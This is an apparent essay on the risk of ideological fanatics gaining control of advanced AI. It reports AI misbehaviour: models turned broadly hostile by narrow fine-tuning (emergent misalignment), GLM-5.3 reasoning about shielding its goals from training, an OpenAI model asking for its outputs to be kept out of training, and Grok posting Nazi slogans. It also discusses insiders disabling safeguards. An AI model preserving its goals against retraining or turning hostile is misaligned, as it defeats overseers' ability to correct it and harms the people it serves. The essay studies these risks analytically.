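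The group would get a model that is some months old and that everyone else could also have. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more intelligent. To make it more capable than frontier models, the group would need the experiments and computing power that make those models so expensive.

If frontier models reached superintelligence and open-weight developers followed with their usual lag, any group with enough hardware could have a superintelligence within about a year. But a developer might decide that such a model was too dangerous to publish, or a government might forbid its publication. The first owner of a superintelligence might also change the world so much in four months that a second owner would hardly matter.

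### Theft and insiders

A trained model is a large collection of numbers that can be copied, so someone could steal one without understanding how it was made. But the thief would have to get past the security of a company that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services, which few terrorist groups could do.

Some states could obtain advanced AI by stealing it. North Korea, one of the three governments that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts as clearly fanatical, is very poor but has skilled hackers. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. American prosecutors have also charged North Koreans with using false identities to get remote jobs at US companies. The motive in these cases was mostly money, but the same skills would be useful for stealing a model.

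A group that stole a model would then need enough hardware to run it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped by the end of 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A small group could run only a tiny fraction of that number, so the model's owner would have far more copies running. The stolen model would also fall behind as the owner trained better ones, unless the group or the model itself could continue the research.

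An insider might avoid much of this difficulty, since they would not need to raise the money or buy the chips. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that even if a superintelligence required a huge data centre, a radicalised computer scientist with access to one might be able to build it there. An insider could also copy a model for people outside, disable its safeguards or secretly change what it was trained to do.

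Kallenborn and Ackerman thought that removing a superintelligence's safeguards would take a fairly strong understanding of how those safeguards worked, but they saw no clear reason to suppose that such skills would be unusual in terrorist organisations, or even among lone attackers. This seems to overestimate terrorists' skills, since few people outside the leading companies have worked on those companies' safeguards. The worry is more reasonable when applied to someone who already works at one of them.

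A group could get an insider by sending in one of its own members or by winning over an existing employee. The member would have to qualify for a very competitive job and hide his convictions for years. An employee could be won over without anyone planning it. An engineer with access to a frontier model could come to share an extreme doctrine through online forums like those the Palm Springs bomber used, and his employer might have no reason to notice.

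### What extremists do with AI now

So far extremists have mostly used AI products built by companies. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2025 that terrorists and violent extremists were using generative AI to make and spread propaganda. After ISIS's Afghan branch attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of the group produced video bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders. American investigators said the Palm Springs bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

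These people used products that others had built, and they used them for things that extremists did before AI existed. A convincing newsreader may win recruits, and a chatbot may save an attacker some reading. Both uses are harmful, but neither brings a group noticeably closer to developing a frontier model. There is no public record of an extremist group training or stealing one.

However, public evidence would probably miss the most worrying cases. Researchers can easily find propagandists' videos because propagandists want an audience, but a group quietly altering a capable model, or an ideological faction inside an AI company, would have strong reason to hide. The evidence shows that extremists generally are not AI developers, but it cannot rule out a few exceptions.

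### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Fanatics may make bad scientists, because a person who cannot admit to being wrong will probably find it hard to learn from a failed experiment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists poor reasoning among the handicaps of fanatical movements. Aum Shinrikyo is the best example among sects, because it had most of what it needed apart from good reasoning.

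Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, founded the group in the 1980s. It grew to about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, and some estimates of its wealth exceeded a billion dollars. It recruited at good universities. Its chief chemist had a graduate degree in organic chemistry, its leading biologist had trained as a virologist, and its head of science had studied astrophysics.

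Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for the Japanese parliament in 1990, and all lost. Kallenborn and Ackerman say the sect turned to violence after this defeat, but members had murdered a lawyer who opposed it, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989. Asahara came to believe that Aum must start the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The sect sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to find uranium, and members broke into a Mitsubishi research centre to look for military technology.

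Most of Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to develop weapons failed. The sect never came close to having a nuclear weapon. It tried several times to spread disease or poison around Tokyo in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody. In one of these attacks it used a practically harmless vaccine strain of bacteria. It did learn to make the nerve agent sarin, but the factory it built to produce tonnes of it never worked as intended. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where thousands more were injured. Aum had made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Many more people would have died if the sarin had been purer and the attackers had released it less crudely.

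Some of these failures had little to do with doctrine. Making such weapons takes practical knowledge that people gain over years of working with others who have it, and a degree in a related subject is a poor substitute. Governments not led by a prophet have also taken years over similar programmes.

Asahara's leadership added to the sect's difficulties. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), concluded that its hierarchy had made it easy to start weapons programmes and pay for them, but had also misdirected them and limited what they achieved. Asahara could order a project because of a vision. He gave work to people he trusted, who were not always the most capable, and secrecy kept them from asking outside experts for help. The sect moved from one weapon to another without mastering most of them.

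The same devotion also helped Aum. Its scientists worked long hours on dangerous projects and carried on despite disappointments and despite repeated accidents that would have closed an ordinary laboratory. A group that keeps trying may eventually succeed, and Aum had several years to try because the police were slow to investigate a registered religion.

An AI project might suffer less from these weaknesses. Aum often couldn't tell whether a weapon worked until it attacked someone with it. A programmer can test a model in minutes, and the group's beliefs don't affect the result. Programmers can also get some of the practical knowledge that Aum's members lacked from existing AI models, at least for writing software. But building a frontier model takes many more specialists than making a batch of sarin, and a leader who chose them for their loyalty would have few to choose from.

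### The German and Soviet bombs

Governments can compel people to work for them, so a state with a fanatical doctrine has more chances to overcome its own mistakes. People often cite the German nuclear programme of the Second World War as proof that such a state will fail anyway.

Germany began with a considerable lead, but the Nazis' racial laws gave their enemies some of the best physicists in the world. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Hahn's longtime collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that July because of her Jewish ancestry, worked out what the experiment meant with her nephew Otto Frisch, also a refugee. In Britain in 1940, Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, showed that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Hans Bethe, who had lost his university post in Germany in 1933, later led the theoretical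 work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

Nazi doctrine also affected physics, but did less damage there. Two Nobel prizewinners, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led a movement for "German physics" that rejected Einstein's relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. In 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, a "white Jew" for defending these theories. But Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared him the following year, and the movement lost influence during the war. The physicists in the nuclear programme used modern theory throughout.

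The German scientists also failed for more ordinary reasons. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the government never made the enormous industrial effort needed to build one. By a common estimate, it spent about a thousandth of the $2 billion spent by the United States. The scientists chose a reactor design that needed heavy water, most of which came from a single Norwegian plant that saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked. By the end of the war they had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

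Historians disagree about Heisenberg's part in Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. Some think he misunderstood how a bomb would work, and others think he did not much want to build one. Neither explanation has much to do with Nazi doctrine. Nazi ideology probably did more to help the Allies succeed than to make the Germans fail, because even if Meitner, Frisch and Bethe had stayed, Germany would have had to find the factories, materials and money for a bomb while fighting most of the other great powers.

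The Soviet Union was at least as dogmatic, yet it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Stalin's government had murdered or imprisoned many scientists. In 1948 it backed Trofim Lysenko, whose theory of heredity was false, and drove geneticists who disagreed with him out of their posts. Communist philosophers wanted to treat physics the same way, and in 1949 they were preparing a conference to condemn relativity and quantum theory as "idealist".

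According to later recollections, Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the philosophers were right. Kurchatov answered that without these theories there would be no bomb. The conference never took place. Stalin reportedly said to leave the physicists in peace, since he could always shoot them later. The story may be embellished, but Soviet physicists certainly kept their theories, while geneticists had to give up theirs for more than a decade.

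Stealing secrets also helped. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and later worked at the secret Los Alamos laboratory, spied out of conviction rather than for money. In 1945 he gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, has estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Espionage did not supply uranium or reactors, and the government used large numbers of prisoners to build the industry that did.

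Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets the design of an atomic bomb, but they needed four more years to build one, and in that time the United States remained the only nuclear power. A stolen AI model is already built and needs only suitable computers, so the delay after a theft might be much shorter.

These cases suggest that dogma does the most harm to technical work when a leader uses it to decide who may work and which results they may report. Stalin made an exception for physics because he wanted the bomb. A fanatical state that wanted a superintelligence could do the same for its programmers, however strictly it policed everyone else. Asahara's sect would have found this harder, because his visions governed almost every part of it. An ideological faction inside an AI company would have the least trouble, since it could leave the company's working methods as they were.

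### Taking over a company or a state

Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, at least in the near to medium term. Their conclusion covered engineered diseases and nuclear war as well as AI. They thought a direct attack on this scale would take scientific skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one backed by a state.

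Kallenborn and Ackerman were less reassuring about the longer term. They put the immediate risk from a superintelligence at zero because nobody had built one, but they expected the risk to jump as soon as somebody did and to grow as knowledge of the method spread. They did not expect safety standards to help much, because terrorists would ignore them. Governments and companies would presumably respond with controls. The analysis was published in 2023, so part of the near term it covers has already passed.

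Their verdict also concerned only terrorists and other non-state groups, not governments that already hold fanatical views. The three regimes that Althaus and co-authors put in this category produce 0.5% of world output, or roughly $600 billion of somewhat more than $110 trillion a year. A single data centre of the size planned for Colossus 2 would cost about a tenth of their combined annual output, and they would still need someone to sell them the chips. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, but it had decades to do so, and nuclear weapon designs did not become obsolete every few months.

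These figures cover only the groups that are fanatical now. In the German election of 1928 the Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote, and less than five years later Hitler was chancellor of one of the world's leading scientific nations. An estimate of the danger based on the party's resources in 1928 would have been far too low. Althaus and co-authors worry that this could happen again, because democracy has weakened in many countries over the past two decades and fanatical movements have often done well in times of upheaval. They also mention reasons for hope, including that fanatics have difficulty forming broad coalitions.

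A movement that took control of a leading AI country today would also take control of its existing data centres. It might drive away many of the best researchers, as the Nazis did, but the trained models would still be there. The more of the research AI could do by itself, the less the new rulers would need the researchers who left.

A company is easier to gain control of than a state. Someone might buy one, rise through its management or found it. Kallenborn and Ackerman include "an erratic tech billionaire" among the people who might seek to rule the world if they saw a chance. Such a person might hold no recognised extremist doctrine at first and adopt one only after acquiring the means to act on it.

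The high cost of frontier AI keeps cells, sects and poor regimes from building it, but it also concentrates the most capable systems in a handful of companies, most of them in one country. Anyone who gained control of one of these companies would immediately have some of the most capable AI. Better security and limits on chip sales can hinder outsiders, but they do very little to stop people who already have lawful authority over a company's buildings, staff and models.

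## If nobody can control the AI: the argument that the builder's values make no difference

An extremist group that took over a leading AI company would also acquire the company's methods for making its AI follow orders. If those methods failed on a superintelligence, the AI might never adopt the group's doctrine. Some researchers argue that it would then make no difference who had built the AI.

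### The argument of 2004

Yudkowsky answered the al-Qaeda question by saying that he would worry about terrorists when he had finished worrying about well-meaning researchers in universities and companies. He thought that designers without a technical solution to alignment cannot control what their AI does, so their intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". He also thought that the researchers, with millions of dollars in venture capital, were far more likely than terrorists to build a superintelligence first.

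He predicted that an AI built by al-Qaeda would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. As with the smiling faces, the AI would have learned only a symbol of what its programmers valued. It would kill everyone by using up the Earth as material for the copies.

Yudkowsky added, sarcastically, that this was much more worrisome than a solar system full of smiley faces. He considered the two outcomes the same because everyone dies in both, and neither gives the builders anything they wanted. Al-Qaeda, for example, would have no believers left to govern. The image would work equally well with *The Communist Manifesto*, because it does not depend on what the Qur'an teaches or what Muslims believe.

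The argument assumes that people can build a superintelligence without being able to control it. Yudkowsky thought this likely because he considered wiping out humanity a much easier engineering problem than making an AI safe. A team could try designs until one began to improve itself, without understanding why it worked. Faster computers would keep lowering the skill this required.

In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that good intentions are "not only common, they're cheap". He thought the important difference between AI researchers was whether they understood that a single misstep could be fatal. The economist Robin Hanson replied that even an AI designed to serve everyone's considered wishes would express its designers' own preferences, and that many people would see the attempt to build it as an act of war. Hanson's objection matters only if the designers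 can control the AI, in which case other people have good reason to care what the designers want.

### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book-length version of the argument in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. This claim applies to a careful company as much as to a terrorist network. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), a post about a video on the book, presents the argument as a claim about where AI development is already heading.

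The reasoning has changed somewhat with the technology. In 2004 Yudkowsky was mostly criticising people who wanted to write down a few moral principles for an AI. Developers now adjust billions of numbers until an AI's outputs score well, without writing its goals or being able to read them from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Similarly, an AI that earned high scores for pious answers might come to want something that had merely accompanied piety during training.

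According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the book advises delaying superintelligence everywhere until someone can guarantee alignment. This would change who is likely to build it first. If the leading companies obeyed a ban, the remaining projects would belong to people willing to break it, and nobody could assume that they meant well.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The first question matters most for judging extremists. Their goals are as irrelevant as anyone else's if nobody can solve alignment, but could decide the future if it turns out to be fairly easy.

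### When only some of the values get through

The claim that intentions are irrelevant is strongest when the AI gets none of the builder's values. Yudkowsky also considered a case in which it gets some of them. He imagined human values as a sum of many parts, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ and so on, perhaps to *U*₂₄₅. Programmers who believe in ten great principles try to give their AI the first ten parts, but their method is sloppy, so the AI gets rough copies, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀. It then acts wrongly wherever a copy differs from the original, and it ignores the other 235 parts.

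Yudkowsky doubted that such naive programmers would get even this far. But if they did, the outcome would depend on which ten principles they chose, and therefore on who they were.

Suppose a charity and an extremist movement each pass on about half of their values to the AI they build. The charity's AI might keep everyone fed and healthy but have no notion of freedom. The movement's doctrine might tell believers to punish their enemies but spare those who repent. If its AI learned to punish enemies but not to spare the repentant, the result would be worse than the doctrine itself. If the AI's definition of a believer were too strict, it would punish the movement's own members too.

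A hostile doctrine may be particularly dangerous when an AI learns a distorted version of it, because the doctrine is about people. An AI whose only goal was to copy a book would have no use for humans and no reason to make them suffer, but one that had partly learned a duty to punish would need people to punish. An extremist group that partly succeeded at alignment could therefore do more harm than one that failed completely.

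According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary of the general case for expecting disaster from superhuman AI, a large enough departure from ideal values would probably be catastrophic, but nobody knows how large. Human beings already differ greatly in what they want, and developers using imperfect methods might still produce an AI whose values fall well within that human range.

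This is good news if the developers are decent, but extremists also fall within the human range. If the errors in training are smaller than the difference between an aid worker's values and an ISIS commander's, then an AI trained by the commander would recognisably share his aims. We therefore have less reason to expect extremists to fail if ordinary developers are likely to succeed.

### Who deserves the first worry

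The claim that well-meaning researchers will probably get there first concerns who is ahead, and it has held up well, since companies and not terrorists build the leading models. It does not concern how much harm each builder would do. The two can be combined in a simple formula. Let *q* be the chance that a given builder is first and *t* the chance that its values reach the AI in some recognisable form. Let *D* be the harm if none of them do, which is the same for every builder, and *B* the harm if some do. The expected harm from that builder is then

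*q* × [(1 − *t*) × *D* + *t* × *B*].

Yudkowsky's argument amounts to setting *t* close to zero. *B* then drops out, and only *q* distinguishes one builder from another.

Whether companies or extremists are the greater danger depends heavily on *t*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ordinary companies have a 99% chance of being first and extremists 1%, that *D* is human extinction, and that a company whose values get through does no harm. If *t* is 10% for both, the companies are the greater danger unless the extremists' success would be more than about 880 times as bad as extinction. If *t* is 90%, that threshold falls to about 11 times. Some people think nothing could be worse than extinction, while others think endless torture on a vast scale would be far worse, so people could agree on the probabilities and still disagree about whom to worry about first.

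The formula only ranks dangers, so a group can rank low and still be dangerous. By Yudkowsky's account, an al-Qaeda AI would kill everyone. He advised people to focus on the likelier source of the same disaster. That is sensible if effort is limited and the same technical work would help against both, but it is no reason to let a terrorist group have a data centre.

The builder's values also affect whether anyone switches on an uncontrollable AI. A company or separatist movement convinced that its AI would kill everyone would have a compelling reason to stop, but an efilist group would not. The argument that values make no difference therefore applies only after someone has decided to switch the AI on.

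### Training that makes a model broadly hostile

Experiments on current models give some idea of how much a builder's values shape an AI. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text by many people, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis that this second stage builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the text, and so gives it a mix of their values. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in one open model the internal patterns behind four character traits formed within the first 0.22% of the initial training. Later training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the patterns.

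A group that altered an existing model would be adding its doctrine to the large amount of other material the model had already been trained on. If it instead trained a model from scratch on only its own writings, it would have far too little text to make the model capable.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a little further training can change a model much more than its trainers intend. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The examples contained no politics or violence. The altered model produced answers that praised AI rule over humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named Nazi leaders. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none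 of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers also produced the effect by rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number and carries very little information, so they suspected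 that training had drawn on something already present in the model.

They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later searched a million web documents for text connected with similar patterns in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They kept finding stories about villains and domination.

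These models therefore became malicious fairly easily, but in a generic way. A group that trained a model to be cruel to its enemies might get something closer to a film villain than to a believer, with no more loyalty to the group than to anyone else. Hostility also tends to spread beyond the subject of the training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers on medicine, the subject of the training, predicts the rate on do-it-yourself repairs. Adjusting the ordinary training settings could not generally reduce the spread without also making the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

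A hostile answer is not always evidence of a hostile goal. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on this subject needs stronger evidence, reports the results of training models on harmless examples of aesthetic and scatological preferences. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with the 4.0% that another team had found after training on malicious code. Misaligned answers at these low rates might only mean that unusual training has disturbed the model.

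Other training has much stronger effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the extent of the misalignment varied considerably from one question to another. A superintelligence that consistently pursued a goal would be very different from a chatbot that still gives acceptable answers to most prompts.

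Wang and colleagues also reversed the change. After further training on about 200 harmless examples, the model trained on insecure code no longer gave misaligned answers. Today, a company that recovered its model from extremists could probably repair it this way. But a superintelligence might not let people retrain it.

### Teaching a model a creed

Extremists would presumably want their AI to hold a particular doctrine, so experiments on whole worldviews are more relevant to them. Betley and colleagues found in later work that very small cues can lead a model to adopt a worldview. They trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in that century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention. Facts that are harmless individually can together lead a model to take on the persona of a historical figure, and *Consistency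 Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) includes Hitler among the figures it studied.

It is harder to establish whether the model believes what it says in such a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the outlooks of 15 historical characters, some real and some typical of their period. They tested claims that are now considered false but that the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's supposed belief that light travels through an invisible aether. They used a probe, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model treated each claim as true. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also challenged the model to defend the claims and asked it questions whose answers depended on them.

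Researchers compared three kinds of training on the model Llama 3.3 70B. One used examples of a character answering questions. Another, known as character training, worked from a short written description of the character's outlook. The third used harmful advice and produced emergent misalignment.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended false claims when challenged | Reasoned from false claims |
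|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The tests used different claims. The probe figure for harmful advice comes from statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them. These statements moved more than any others. The harmful-advice model gave openly misaligned answers only 6% of the time in a separate check, so little of the internal change was visible in its conversation.

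Character training is the closest of the three to teaching a creed. A group that used it might get a model that defended the doctrine and drew conclusions from it, and the group could easily come to think the model believed the doctrine. The probe results suggest that the model would still keep much of its earlier picture of the world. But as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may measure how plausible or familiar a statement is, and "belief" may be the wrong word for what they found. A test on aether and other factual errors also can't show whether a superintelligence would act on a doctrine once it no longer needed its trainers' approval.

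Religious and political movements also teach through stories, which affect language models in unexpected ways. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insulted the adviser, who then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model did the same to rude users in 16% of conversations, but never to polite ones. In another experiment, the model trained on stories whose characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. It became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

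A movement that trained an AI on its stories could therefore pass on attitudes that its writers had never stated or noticed. The movement also could not be sure that the AI would imitate the hero. In these experiments, the assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones, than from dismissive ones. An AI trained on tales of holy war might learn more from a patient adviser in the background than from the warrior.

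The rude-user result also weakens the hope that a hostile AI would turn on its makers, because hostility can spread from one subject to another and still depend on how someone treats the model. This kind of hostility might not work as extremists wanted, but their victims could not count on it failing.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions, and one of the new instructions was not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The company deleted posts and apologised. It blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, saying that they had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

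80,000 Hours treats the episode as an example of a company losing control of its own system. xAI said it had wanted honest and useful answers, but Grok produced Nazi slogans. Grok was repeating an ideology that appeared many times in the human writing it was trained on, and the new instructions had pushed it in roughly that direction. The result looks more like a distorted version of what the company wanted than something completely unrelated, such as a solar system full of smiley faces.

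The episode suggests that extremists could easily get an AI to repeat their slogans, but that this would be weak evidence that the AI would act on them. A few lines of instructions led Grok to produce the slogans, and xAI stopped them by changing the instructions. Grok was replying to other people's posts and, as far as anyone knows, had no plan to put Nazism into practice. A superintelligence could likewise endorse a doctrine only because of its instructions and then do something entirely different.

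### Models that think about their own training

A more capable model may also consider how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an example from GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, noticed it while reading transcripts of routine tests. The model occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common later. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training.

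In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. It could behave well during training so that its goals weren't changed, then pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning developed from its attempts to work out what would earn a reward. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes asked the company to exclude its outputs from training.

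This could frustrate an extremist group in two ways. A model it stole or seized might try to keep the goals its original developers gave it. The group might also train a model that professed the doctrine only because doing so earned rewards. Such a model could also misjudge what its trainers wanted. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still wrongly conclude that obeying every instruction will earn the reward. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that testing could not guarantee that an AI had acquired the intended values, and this problem is worse when the model reasons about its tests.

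The evidence that models deliberately resist changes to their goals is still weak. It consists of examples from transcripts, and models reasoned this way only occasionally. A model may write that it wants to protect a goal without being able to do so, and training on a few thousand examples was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour drastically. If a group did instil its doctrine in a much more capable model, the group could benefit from the model resisting later attempts to remove the doctrine.

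Nobody knows how much of a current model's character would survive in a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals that look harmless in a weak system to produce very different results in a powerful one. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If that is right, a faction inside an AI company could start to affect a superintelligence's values years before anyone built it, by changing how the company trains its ordinary models.

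## If the group can control the AI: when technical skill makes the outcome worse

An extremist group might solve all these problems and have a superintelligence that does what the group wants. That would prevent the accident Yudkowsky feared, in which tiny copies of a holy book fill the solar system. But the group would then get the world it intended, which for some groups could be worse than the accident.

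### When more skill lowers the expected value

Let *p* be the chance that a group can control the superintelligence it builds. Let *V*(controlled) be the value of the world the group would then create, and *V*(uncontrolled) the value of the world that would result if the AI escaped its control. The expected value is

*p* × *V*(controlled) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(uncontrolled).

If the group becomes more skilled and *p* rises by a small amount *d*, the expected value changes by *d* × [*V*(controlled) − *V*(uncontrolled)]. More skill therefore helps only if the group's intended world is better than the world an uncontrolled AI would produce. If the intended world is worse, more skill makes the expected outcome worse for everyone else.

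AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes the common premise that an uncontrolled AI would produce a world "about as bad as an empty universe". We can give that world a value of 0 and compare three builders. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Builder | *V*(controlled) | Expected value if *p* = 10% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning company | 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
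| Group seeking oppressive rule | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Group seeking endless punishment | −1,000 | −100 | −500 | −900 |

Greater technical skill makes the outcome much better if the company controls the AI, and slightly better if the oppressive group does. It makes the outcome worse if the group that wants endless punishment is in control.

The middle row is the most open to dispute. Its value of 5 is based on the assumption that life under the regime would be a little better than no life at all. Someone who thought it would be a little worse might use −5, and technical skill would then make the outcome worse in that row too.

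Outsiders also rarely know which kind of group they are dealing with. Suppose a group has a 95% chance of wanting only to rule and a 5% chance of wanting endless punishment. Its intended world is then worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −45, so the small chance of the worst aim outweighs the large chance of the milder one. This result depends on how much worse than extinction endless punishment would be.

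### What could be worse than extinction

Extinction would end all human suffering along with all human happiness. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A few mistakes could cause such suffering, but a group that wanted it would cause it more directly.

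The most obvious reason to want others to suffer is retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Most people hold this view to some extent. But as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out, they usually want to punish a fairly small number of serious offenders, and not in an extreme or permanent way. A fanatical doctrine can remove both limits by counting everyone who disagrees as a wrongdoer and holding that they can never redeem themselves.

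Torturers have faced practical limits even when they had no moral ones. The Khmer Rouge tortured prisoners at Tuol Sleng more cruelly than any need for information or deterrence seems to have required, but guards get tired and victims die. A superintelligence would not get tired, and it might be able to keep its victims alive indefinitely. If computers can run conscious minds, it could also create new victims easily.

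Other features of extremist doctrines would make a world worse, though not necessarily worse than nothing. Extremists' aims may leave no room for other people's. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom could agree on a society whose members are both blissful and wise, but no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Many fanatics also object to an enormous range of harmless things. In the early 1990s, a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia that later supplied members to al-Qaeda banned *The Smurfs*, a children's cartoon, as a Western plot. An AI that enforced rules like these on everyone would prevent most of the ways people might live well.

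Opponents can often bargain with ordinary rulers, for example by offering wealth or recognition in return for milder treatment. A group that considers its values sacred sees such a bargain as a betrayal, and may kill its own side's leaders for making one. Islamist militants murdered Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 after he made peace with Israel. In 1995 Yigal Amir, a Jewish extremist, murdered Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for being willing to give up land. A leader who alone commanded a superintelligence would no longer need to fear such followers, so he might be freer to compromise than leaders are now, if he wanted to.

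Victory might not end the cruelty either. Althaus and co-authors describe "purity spirals", in which members compete to prove their commitment by supporting ever harsher measures, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. The definition of an enemy could keep expanding so that there was always somebody left to punish. Some movements also regard suffering as purifying and might impose it on their own members. Althaus and co-authors call these possibilities far-fetched. A purity spiral would also probably need followers whose opinions still mattered to the leader.

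### The survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and co-authors also thought it far-fetched that people would deliberately create endless suffering, until they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have a system for making people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

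Two further questions tested whether people meant it. One asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "Not at all" to "Forever". The other asked what percentage of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted a participant as "consistent and concerning" on a statement only if they agreed with it, chose "Forever" and gave a percentage of at least 1%.

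| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

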